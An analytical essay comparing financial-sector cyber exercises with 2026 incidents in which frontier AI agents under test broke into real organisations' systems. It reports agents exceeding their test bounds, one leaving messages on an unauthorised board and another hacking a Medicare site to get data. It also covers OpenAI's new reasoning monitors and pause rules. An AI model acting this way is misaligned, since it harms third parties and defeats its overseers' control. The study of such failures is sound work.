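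The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* explains that CBEST covers people and processes as well as technology. Because it is a live test, it gives better evidence of a firm's defences than a discussion could. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts CBEST with the American preference for tabletop exercises, and quotes the UK regulators, who found in 2025 that firms still had gaps in their "foundational cyber defenses". In Rowe's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, the regulators warn that a quick fix often leaves the underlying weakness in place.

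This method has a narrower use in testing coordination. A bank can consent to an attack on its own computers but not on its cloud provider's, and few regulators would let a red team disrupt ten banks on the same working day. The red team also needs to imitate current attackers. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is updating CBEST because attackers' capabilities are changing. A red team that works at human speed would give defenders hours they might not have against AI agents.

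### Frontier AI enters the programme

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* sets out three ways AI-enabled attacks could affect finance. In the best case, defenders use AI well enough to fix weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them. In the middle case, the large banks cope, but a failure at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, hits several of them at once. In the worst case, attackers get powerful models quickly, unfixed weaknesses pile up, and many firms are in trouble at the same time.

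Even the best case brings more outages, because a software fix can itself break something. In May 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks published fixes for 26 recorded vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than five in a normal month, and AI had found most of the problems. Suppose each fix has a 1% chance of causing an outage at a bank that installs it. With five fixes, the chance of at least one outage is

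1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%,

and with 26 it is

1 − 0.99²⁶ = 23%.

The 1% is made up, and a careful bank would test each fix first, but attackers can use the weakness during testing. A realistic AI scenario could therefore begin with an urgent fix for software that ten banks share, without needing a brilliant attack. The banks would then discover that the supplier can help only three of them that night.

In November 2026 the Bank confirmed that its 2027 stress test will include a frontier AI scenario. Participants will have to work out how disruption would affect financial stability, and how firms and the sector would respond and restore services. The authorities have also scheduled an exercise for December on how they would coordinate during simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. Business Quarter mentions an industry-wide simulation in October, apparently SIMEX 26, of trouble at a global cloud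 provider.

| Test | Scenario | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK stress test 2022 | Altered payment details at two firms | Completed, findings published in March 2023 |
| UK stress test 2024 | Corrupted settlement data | Completed, findings published in July 2025 |
| G7 exercise 2026 | Cyberattack on all G7 countries | Completed |
| UK industry simulation, October 2026 | Disruption at a global cloud provider | Completed |
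| UK stress test 2026 | Disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers | Under way since April, findings due in summer 2027 |
| UK authorities' exercise, December 2026 | Simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI | Scheduled |
| UK stress test 2027 | Includes a frontier AI scenario | Planned |

The completed tests in the table therefore provide little direct evidence about frontier AI. The cloud simulation is probably the most relevant, because AI agents run on rented machines and many banks share the same few providers. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited recent Microsoft and Google cloud outages as a reason for banks not to rely on a single provider.

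The programme is also slow. The 2026 test began in April and will report in summer 2027, about 15 months later. The July *Financial Stability Report* cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks they can complete has doubled about every four months since 2023. If that continued for 15 months, the tasks would become

2^(15/4) ≈ 13

times as long between the start of a test and its findings. A scenario that looked severe in planning could be routine by publication. Findings about reconnection or out-of-hours decisions should last longer, because they depend on how banks deal with each other. The Bank could publish those early and update the attack separately. Mackinnon and Benjamin already give firms a list of ways to make a scenario harsher, such as a longer outage or a worse time of day, without repeating the whole test.

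### Was the sector ready for Mythos?

The UK had to use its arrangements in practice in spring 2026, in response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. By 22 May, Anthropic had used the model to find 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, which banks use as widely as other organisations do. It had reported 1,596 of them, or about 7%, to the software's maintainers. Someone still has to check the rest, some of which may be false alarms.

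In May CMORG brought together firms, authorities and the National Cyber Security Centre to discuss the new models. It then held a webinar for the sector and issued guidance in June. The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury published a joint statement, and in July the Bank started a forum in which financial institutions with access to advanced models share information with the authorities. The organisers did not have to work out whom to invite before they could start, a problem that was the main lesson recorded from the American exercise in 2024.

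Such a meeting shows that the participants can reach each other, but not that the sector is prepared for an attack. A test of preparedness has to specify the attack, the service at risk and the time limit. For example, an exercise could test the claim that ten large banks could still make payments by the end of the day if AI agents exploited a flaw in software they all use.

The evidence is mixed. Participants in the 2024 stress test knew the sector's response plans and had good scenario models, and the 2018 simulation showed that firms had carried out the previous simulation's recommendations. But the 2025 penetration tests found gaps in basic defences, and banks doubted that they could reconnect in time. *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* doesn't settle the matter. It lists things that firms should do, such as fixing vulnerabilities faster, and warns that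 those that have neglected the basics will become more exposed, but it adds no new expectations. This would make sense if the old rules were sufficient, but the Bank of England, FCA and HM Treasury had not yet tested them against a scenario of this kind.

In its July report, the Bank wanted future tests to examine whether coordination arrangements remain sufficient if AI leaves less time to contain an incident. It also asked whether firms' ability to recover is still good enough. According to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026), the regulators proposed guidance in November that firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch, without backups that an attacker may have corrupted.

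The forum's financial members are institutions with access to advanced models, but the July report's main concern is smaller firms with few security staff. A small bank may depend on a larger competitor, or on the authorities, to pass on warnings. The December exercise could include a small bank and measure how long a warning takes to reach it.

### What AI developers could copy

An impact tolerance could be useful for AI incidents, but it needs a different measure. People notice when a payment system fails because a service stops, but a model can be stolen without interrupting any service. The tolerance should therefore limit how long a danger continues, or how long the people at risk go without a warning.

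One possible shared tolerance is that someone at an affected company who can act must hear about the incident within four hours of the first alert. In the pump manufacturer case, the evaluator took three hours to tell the developer, which would leave the developer one hour to warn the manufacturer. A shared tolerance would count it as a failure if the victim heard nothing, whereas the separate reporting deadlines would not. It would work less well for model theft, because meeting a deadline would not recover copies the thief had already made.

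Much of the financial programme doesn't depend on legal compulsion. Banks join the stress test voluntarily, and AI developers and cloud providers could hold a similar one next year. But they would have no supervisor to read their repair plans and follow up a year later, and no regulator to clear up misunderstood rules. A cloud provider may believe that customer confidentiality forbids it to warn a power company, just as banks believed that fairness forbade them to prioritise some payments over others. If that belief is wrong, someone with authority has to correct it before an incident.

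Financial regulators may gain some of this influence indirectly. The UK has a regime for critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the July report stresses the need to put it into operation. The report also warns that banks could come to depend on a few AI companies for their defences. An AI developer that banks rely on this much would be an obvious candidate for the regime, or at least for observing the stress test. But either role would cover the developer only as a supplier to banks, so any benefit to hospitals or electricity distributors would be incidental.

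The financial sector's shared infrastructure is harder to copy for AI security. After an attack corrupts a bank's data, the payment system may still hold clean records that the bank can use to rebuild its own. No organisation holds a comparable record of everything an AI agent did, so a test should check basics such as whether the different companies' logs use the same clock.

Because there are few frontier developers, it is easy to bring them all together but harder for them to be candid. The Bank kept participants' identities confidential during the 2024 test, so it could report that "some participants" had misread a rule. If only five AI developers took part in an exercise, their competitors could probably guess which one had failed to reach its cloud provider. Adding cloud providers, evaluators and power companies would make each participant harder to identify, and would let developers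 practise contacting the organisations they would need to reach.

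## Real incidents in 2026 compared with the exercises

In 2026, AI models under test broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. These incidents also tested coordination, although nobody had planned them for that purpose. They show who knew about the danger, whom they told and how long it took. Unlike the exercises, they had no facilitator to step in when somebody failed to contact someone.

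The public record is detailed enough to reconstruct three cases. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Earlier in the year, a faulty test environment at Irregular, the security firm that employs some of Gekker's co-authors, let models from four developers into real companies' systems. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, but the government did not hear about it until September.

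### Early warnings at OpenAI

The table combines the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who knew what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | The warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
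| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking test | They advised that the test could continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over an internal server | They repaired it and told JFrog, which makes the software, about a flaw |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face found an intruder in its production systems | It shut the intruder out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that the intruder was an AI system, but not whose | It told the public and said that it had gone to the police |
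| 17 July | OpenAI did not suspect its own models | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert led OpenAI to its agents | It told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | Both companies knew | OpenAI told the public |

The first warning came more than six weeks before the break-in. By 27 June, responders had worked out that the agents were leaving each other messages. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

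These gaps delayed the first call to Hugging Face, because the people who might have made it did not know there was anything to report. They are not strictly hand-offs, since they were inside one company.

JFrog heard about the flaw in its software within a day. Security teams have a settled routine for reporting such flaws, which covers what to write and where to send it. OpenAI had no comparable routine for agents that had started to cooperate without permission, and it later acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

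The two accounts OpenAI published on 26 August differ slightly on how much this mattered. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they "should have". The independent review published the same day does not settle the question. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out all the earlier warnings.

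### Two companies investigating the same attack

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and their access ended the following Monday. Bloomberg's Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

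Hugging Face still did well to catch the intruder by itself. It then had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Without a model it could run itself, the analysis might have taken much longer. OpenAI gave the company access to its programme for trusted cyber defenders after the first analysis was over.

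OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, with OpenAI asking as a worried customer, but neither realised that they had the same problem. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Together these facts made the link fairly clear.

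The date when Hugging Face first noticed the server name is not public. If it already had the name on 17 July, one more question during that exchange could have identified the attacker three days sooner. OpenAI would also have had a chance to stop the agents before 19 July, when they gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

Because of the delay, Hugging Face also had to spend the week after it removed the intruder planning for a criminal who might come back. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already complained to the police when OpenAI came forward, and that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint.

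In a 28 July update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had also used four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, and that it would keep notifying the services' owners directly. If an account belonged to a customer of the service, the owner would then have to pass the warning on, which adds another hand-off.

### One evaluator, four developers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which began on Thursday 23 July, two days after the announcement. The company stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It went through 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and by Friday it had found three incidents, the earliest dating from April. In each, a model had entered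 a real organisation's systems from an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three victims. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. The third had not replied when Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

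Irregular thus learned of a fault in its own environment from a customer. Part of the reason is how rare the incidents were. Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were involved. If somebody had read 1,000 of them at random, the chance of picking at least one of the six would have been

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 4%.

Spot checks would almost certainly have missed the problem, but directly testing whether the machines could reach the internet would have found it before the first run. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have done more of this testing.

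*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that once Irregular knew, it told the other developers in late July. The developers then made separate announcements. The AI Incident Database dates Meta's case to 5 August, and OpenAI also disclosed a case that month. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. According to *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026), Google had known since July and went public only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the case.

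The date of the public announcement matters little to a victim warned privately in July, but it matters more to people trying to understand the danger. Constantin points out that four companies losing control of four models would be alarming news about what AI can do, while one badly configured test environment is a problem with a supplier. For seven weeks, the public could not tell how much of what happened was due to the test environment rather than to what AI can do.

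It is still unclear how many organisations the models broke into. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* treats all the disclosures as a single issue that began in one test scenario, and mentions that different models attacked the same real website. However, Anthropic describes three different scenarios. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that a shared cause does not make several incidents one incident. He is right, and the difference matters in practice because a shared cause can be fixed once, but each victim has to be warned separately. If several developers' models attacked the same company, each developer may assume that another has already warned it.

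Irregular says it made sure the affected parties were notified, but gives no dates. It also says it waited to publish its post until "all relevant customers" had commented. The Record's article about the post names only Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as having done so. When the article was published, neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had told any regulator.

A shared evaluator changes the pattern of failures more than the average number. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If four developers use four independent evaluators, the chance that all four are affected at once is

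0.05⁴ ≈ 1 in 160,000.

If all four developers share one evaluator, the chance that they are all affected at once is 5%. That figure is invented. The expected number of affected developers is 0.2 whether or not they share an evaluator, but responders find four simultaneous cases harder to handle than one case every few years, especially if all four developers want the evaluator's logs in the same week. The one advantage of sharing is that the evaluator knows all its customers and can warn them in a day.

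### How Canberra found out

The Australian case began with a request to research medical spending. An internal OpenAI agent could not get all the data it wanted, so it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. In Australian time, the delay breaks down as follows:

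| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours | OpenAI, whose e-mail lay unopened at Services Australia |
| 11 to 19 September | About 8 days | OpenAI, Services Australia and, from 15 September, the Australian Cyber Security Centre |

The last period ended when the news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute. By then three months had passed since the break-in. (The figure of 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* combines an American date for the break-in with an Australian one for the e-mail. The gap was 83 days.)

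OpenAI sent its warning to the address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked this inbox once a day, and the minister responsible said that it attracted hoaxes. The warning went to an official address at the right organisation, and anyone checking the documents would have found a working channel. The message still waited until somebody opened the day's mail, much as the cloud provider's notice waited in the billing department.

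However, the inbox delayed the warning by a day and a half, and OpenAI had already held the information for at least 29 days. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government Website, Albanese Says*, the company explained that it was investigating the facts and what information the agent had accessed. Some checking was reasonable, because OpenAI had found the case in a review of billions of runs and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But it could have sent a two-line warning in August and the details later. After seeing the e-mail, Services Australia took about four days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw.

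OpenAI also had better opportunities to disclose the break-in. Hashim reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and that another executive met senior officials on 14 September. Apparently neither mentioned the break-in. They may not have known about it, since a security team's findings do not automatically reach the people who meet ministers. The officials at the 14 September meeting may not have known either, although Services Australia was already investigating.

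### Which failures the exercises had foreseen

The table applies the five questions to the three cases.

| Question | Hugging Face | Irregular | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone tell the right party? | Only a week after the attack had ended | Anthropic tried to within three days of finding the incidents; the dates for other victims are not public | Yes, but through a slow inbox |
| Did the parties agree on what was serious? | No. On-call staff let the test continue | They still disagree on whether it was one incident | No. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability", and the Prime Minister saw an incident of "extreme concern" |
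| Did anyone have the authority to act? | Apparently, but OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who decides | Yes. Anthropic stopped its tests in a day | Yes |
| Did they have the skills and tools? | Partly. Safety filters blocked the victim's analysis | No. Nobody was checking for real internet access | Yes |
| Did it happen in time? | No. The agents did much of their work in 13 hours, over a weekend | No. The attacks were over before anyone noticed | No. OpenAI spent a month checking |

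Several of these failures had already come up in exercises. The officials in RAND's European games could not agree on when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a crisis, and OpenAI's responders had a similar problem on a smaller scale on 27 June. RAND's American players wanted faster ways to identify an attacker. Hugging Face also needed to identify its attacker, but it got the answer from another company's security team rather than an intelligence agency. The main recorded lesson of CISA's first exercise was the importance of knowing whom to contact, which would have helped in Australia.

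The real incidents match the exercises less closely in how the victims found out. Most scenarios, like RAND's Robot Insurgency, begin with damage that everybody can see. In the real cases, two companies and a government agency learned from an AI developer that its model had been inside their systems. An exercise could reproduce this by giving evidence only to the developer's players while the victim's players work as normal. The organisers would then measure how long it takes for the victim to be told.

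The failure at a shared evaluator seems to have been the least expected. Evaluators usually appear in these discussions as part of the solution, as they did in RAND's European games. In this incident, the evaluator's environment was the route to the victims, and the same fault affected four competing developers. Financial supervisors had already considered the general problem of a shared supplier, and the Bank of England's 2026 stress test is about one. A similar exercise for AI could open with an evaluator discovering that a test environment it uses for four customers is connected to the internet. Its lawyer then asks whether each contract's confidentiality clause allows it to tell the other three.

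Hugging Face's trouble with safety filters was probably also new. An exercise without working systems would struggle to expose it, because players who say "we analyse the logs with AI" will usually get the answer they expect. A drill would expose it in an afternoon if the victim's staff submitted a realistic log to the model they planned to use.

Three cases are too few to show how common these failures are. The cases are known because somebody looked for them, and two were found only in the searches that followed the Hugging Face incident. Hashim also cites research by the safety organisation Transluce, which found signs of OpenAI agents trying to hack websites from early March until mid-September. Coordination may have gone better or worse in unpublished incidents.

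The cases are also weak evidence on whether exercises help. OpenAI took part in CISA's 2024 exercise on sharing information and was still slow to contact the Australian government two years later. This does not show that the exercise was useless. The people who attended may not have been the ones who handled the 2026 incident, the scenario was different, and there is no way to know how OpenAI would have acted without the exercise. A written threshold might not have stopped the test on 27 June either, because the staff on call might have decided that the activity fell just below it.

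### A leak and a joint statement

Two disclosures later in the year tested a different kind of hand-off, in which someone must warn thousands of organisations about a weakness without helping attackers exploit it.

In October, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that the fixes came out on 21 October. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that word had leaked earlier, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*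 (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies had told the US government first. Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards. The companies say the findings do not affect those standards. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was real after a briefing from the Americans.

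| | PHP | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Who was supposed to hear first | The people who maintain PHP | The US government |
| What the public heard first | Rumours of a flaw without a fix | A joint statement without details |
| What users could do | Wait or limit access, then install the fix | Begin moving to newer standards |
| How long the remedy takes | Hours or days for a well-run site | Months or years |

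The second disclosure was more orderly, and the two rival companies deserve credit for announcing their similar findings together. The four developers who used Irregular's environment did not make a joint announcement. But part of the difference comes from the problems being disclosed. PHP's maintainers could hope to keep the secret for the few days they needed to finish the fixes. Replacing the internet's cryptography takes much longer, so waiting until every user was ready would have delayed disclosure for years.

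The vagueness also means that a bank that knows only that "some" cryptography is weak cannot tell which of its systems to replace first, unless its government passes on more details. Countries that Washington has not briefed are in the same position. Bitcoin's price also fell sharply. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that a standard common in online finance is unaffected, so the press may already have supplied a detail that the companies left out. It is too soon to judge whether withholding the methods has kept attackers from finding them.

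### New clocks at OpenAI and Irregular

OpenAI has changed its rules on when to stop a test. A program now monitors the models' written reasoning and actions, and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, responders have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule is an improvement because staff now need a reason to continue after one of the most severe alerts.

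OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible but flattering, since OpenAI had improved the monitor with hindsight from the incident. The number of false alarms also matters, because staff who get ten a night will become quick to find reasons to dismiss the next alert.

OpenAI has also promised to specify which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test or approve restarting it. It wants to assign responsibility for notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but the 30-minute limits apply to pausing the test, not to notifying those parties.

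A second set of rules concerns publication. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports. The Australian case was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", on which OpenAI intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible", with no number of days given. Delaying a public notice is reasonable, because it can show attackers a hole that the victim has not yet closed. A private warning does not carry that risk, and the victim needs it to close the hole. OpenAI could keep its slow track for public notices and promise victims a warning within, say, three days of finding a probable break-in.

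Irregular plans to document with its customers how each test is set up, to check before each run whether a fictional company name now belongs to somebody real, and to review more of the models' actions by hand. It has also set up an internal team to challenge its own assumptions. For coordination, the most useful proposal is to agree in advance how to share evidence such as model transcripts. Woodward complains that Irregular's plan has no dates, no named owners and no criteria outsiders could use to check the improvements. The plan would therefore fall short of an HSEEP improvement plan.

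Irregular also calls for clearer ways to coordinate across organisations, but does not commit to warning every customer who has used a faulty environment. A commentary in SC Media suggests putting this duty into contracts. An evaluator that finds a serious fault in an environment would have to tell all the customers whose tests ran there, no matter whose test revealed it. It would also have to keep dated records of each run's settings, since otherwise it could not tell who was affected. This seems the most practical remedy for the Irregular case, because it needs no new law and the parties already sign contracts. It would not protect the companies that the models broke into, unless the contract also specifies who must contact them.

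The UK AI Security Institute has shown that fuller reporting is possible, though it risks less by disclosing incidents than a company that sells evaluations does. After unauthorised activity in its own tests, it published the number and nature of the incidents, the models involved and the times of detection, and committed to an independent review. It told The Record that it had notified the people and platforms affected.

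### Does the White House Accord require a warning?

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page text sets out four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator should check it independently. A board committee should receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes any problems.

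All these reports stay with the company and its auditor. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the Accord does not require a company to warn a victim, another developer or a government. It also creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. A company could therefore have followed all four layers in August, told its board about the Australian break-in, fixed the cause and still waited until September to write to Services Australia.

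The third layer also depends on the kind of organisation that failed in the Irregular case. If several signatories hire the same evaluator, one mistake could weaken the independent check at all of them, and the Accord does not instruct the evaluator to tell the other signatories.

Congress could require companies to report incidents. Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* describes two bills that members introduced on 23 July, one of which, the FRONTIER Act, includes incident reporting. It also quotes Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia and warns that companies may hide problems if reporting them automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. Anthropic's quick, voluntary review gives some support to a lenient approach, but Google's silence until a newspaper had the story is evidence against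 it. Laseter's colleague Chris Parker suggests the model of product recalls, in which companies have reasons to come forward and face credible consequences if they don't.

In a recall, the manufacturer also has to reach the car's owners. The Accord has no such requirement, but its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and at one of those meetings they could adopt a similar rule for break-ins.

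## Whether exercises change institutions

An exercise improves coordination only if somebody changes something afterwards. OpenAI and Irregular promised reforms after the incidents of 2026, but it is too early to say whether the reforms will last. Some military and public health exercises took place long enough ago that their aftermath can be studied.

### From an observation to a new phone number

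If the companies in the incident with the stolen access key had rehearsed it a year earlier, the lesson about the billing department would have had to pass through five steps, and it could have been lost at any of them.

| Step | What should happen | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | An evaluator notes that nobody opened the cloud provider's warning | The evaluator writes only that communication was "challenging" |
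| After-action report | The report explains that the provider holds only billing addresses | The sales staff who keep the addresses never see the report |
| Improvement plan | The head of sales must get a 24-hour number from every large customer by 31 March | The plan says "improve communication" and names nobody |
| Changed rule | New contracts require the number | Sales staff object that the extra form annoys customers |
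| Repeat exercise | Somebody rings the numbers on a Saturday night | Nobody rings, and the numbers go out of date as people change jobs |

Emergency planners often distinguish lessons identified from lessons learned. The companies in this example have identified the lesson by the second step, but they have learned it only when someone who can act answers the phone on a Saturday.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest regular tabletop exercises that replay past incidents and near misses, so that staff remember what they learned. They also recommend investigations that look for failures without blaming anyone. Replaying an incident is a good way to check a fix, but an organisation that does nothing else will mainly be ready for incidents like those it has already had.

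### Eligible Receiver, 1997

On 9 June 1997 the US military began a five-day exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. According to a later Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, the team simulated its attacks on power and telephone systems but actually broke into many military computers. It used hacking tools that anyone could get. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, quotes the team's chief targeting officer as saying that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30% of what it could have.

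The exercise showed that the military had no structure or process for coordinating the defence of its networks. Decisions were too slow to keep up with the attacks, and the Department of Defense had no way to work with the rest of the government, allies or companies. In a Joint Staff observation report, a Marine general noted how hard it was to judge when a series of crimes becomes an attack on the country, a judgement that determines whether the police or the military should respond. Officials in RAND's European games had much the same trouble almost thirty years later.

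The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a set of after-action slides, lists a follow-up briefing for the secretary of defense on 3 July, less than three weeks after the exercise ended. By then the NSA had given 80% of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that ran the networks. The Joint Staff planned to assign responsibilities, set a timeline and test the fixes in later exercises, which is close to current HSEEP guidance.

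In February 1998, eight months after the exercise, real attackers broke into military computers through a well-known flaw. Officials wondered whether the attack was connected to possible American operations in the Gulf, but the FBI traced it to two 16-year-olds in California. According to the Joint Chiefs' briefing, the incident, code-named Solar Sunrise, confirmed the exercise's findings. Most of the coordination problems the exercise had identified remained. Legal questions were still open, there was still no effective warning system, and the organisation of the department and the government still hindered a response.

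The military set up a new joint command for defending its networks that December. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) describes the arguments beforehand. Senior officers from the armed services recommended expanding an existing centre in Texas, but the Joint Chiefs chose a new task force near Washington. The Navy objected to giving the task force automatic authority over the systems of forces under attack, and to a draft charter that gave both top positions to the Air Force.

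### Cause or coincidence?

Martelle writes that the exercise "led directly" to what later became US Cyber Command. The order of events fits that claim, but also other explanations. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already called for "extraordinary action" on network defence, and noted that this was the third year in a row with similar recommendations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
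| 1995 | RAND's exercises find no adequate warning system and raise the question of who should be in charge |
| 1996 | Advisers repeat their call for better network defence |
| June 1997 | Eligible Receiver |
| February 1998 | Solar Sunrise |
| December 1998 | The military sets up the joint task force |
| June 1999 | The task force becomes fully operational |
| 2010 | Its successor becomes part of Cyber Command |

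The exercise most plausibly sped up a reform that some people already wanted. Martelle says it did the same for a smaller change, accelerating existing plans for a system of network alert levels. Solar Sunrise then removed an easy excuse for not acting, because nobody could dismiss a real attack as artificial. The records don't show whether the Joint Chiefs would have acted after only one of the two events.

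A reform can also follow an exercise by chance. Suppose a department reorganises its cyber defences in one year out of five anyway. The chance that it does so within 18 months of any given exercise is then

1 − 0.8^1.5 = 28%.

People are also more likely to remember exercises that came before something important, so Eligible Receiver would be less famous if Cyber Command had not been created.

The task force dealt with only part of what the exercise had found. It coordinated the military's networks, where the Joint Chiefs could settle disputes between the Navy and the Air Force. Working with companies and allies required agreement from organisations that the Joint Chiefs did not command. This is discouraging for AI security, because a developer, a cloud provider and an electricity distributor have no common superior who could impose a solution.

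Organisers could get better evidence of whether an exercise caused a change by recording beforehand which changes they already plan. This would have removed much of the doubt about how far the 2024 exercises shaped CISA's AI playbook. A government with twenty agencies to train could go further and randomly choose ten to take part first. Before the other ten take part, it would call all twenty duty desks on the same Saturday night and compare their answers.

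### Cygnus and the exercises before it

In 2016, Britain held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. Its final report found that the country's preparedness and response were "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector* (Peters) reports that the public inquiry into COVID-19 later heard that central government had kept the lessons secret from local government. If so, councils could not correct the weaknesses the exercise had found, because nobody had told them what those were.

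In 2017 the government set up a board to improve preparedness for pandemic influenza. In February 2018 the board recognised that somebody should clarify who counted as a "vulnerable individual" in a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that the government did too little about this. When COVID-19 arrived, most emergency plans did not define vulnerable groups at all, and the others used a narrow medical definition. The only UK-wide pandemic strategy still dated from 2011. More than three years after Cygnus, the third and fourth steps were incomplete.

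Cygnus was about influenza, and an older exercise came closer to predicting COVID-19. On 6 June 2003, after the UK's first case of SARS, which is also caused by a coronavirus, health officials in England and Wales held Exercise Shipshape. They noted the importance of contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity, a strategy for care homes and clearer roles for government departments. Further lessons from exercises held soon afterwards in Scotland and Northern Ireland were that there were too many separate disease plans, and that officials should discuss how to stop a virus spreading as well as how to cope with it.

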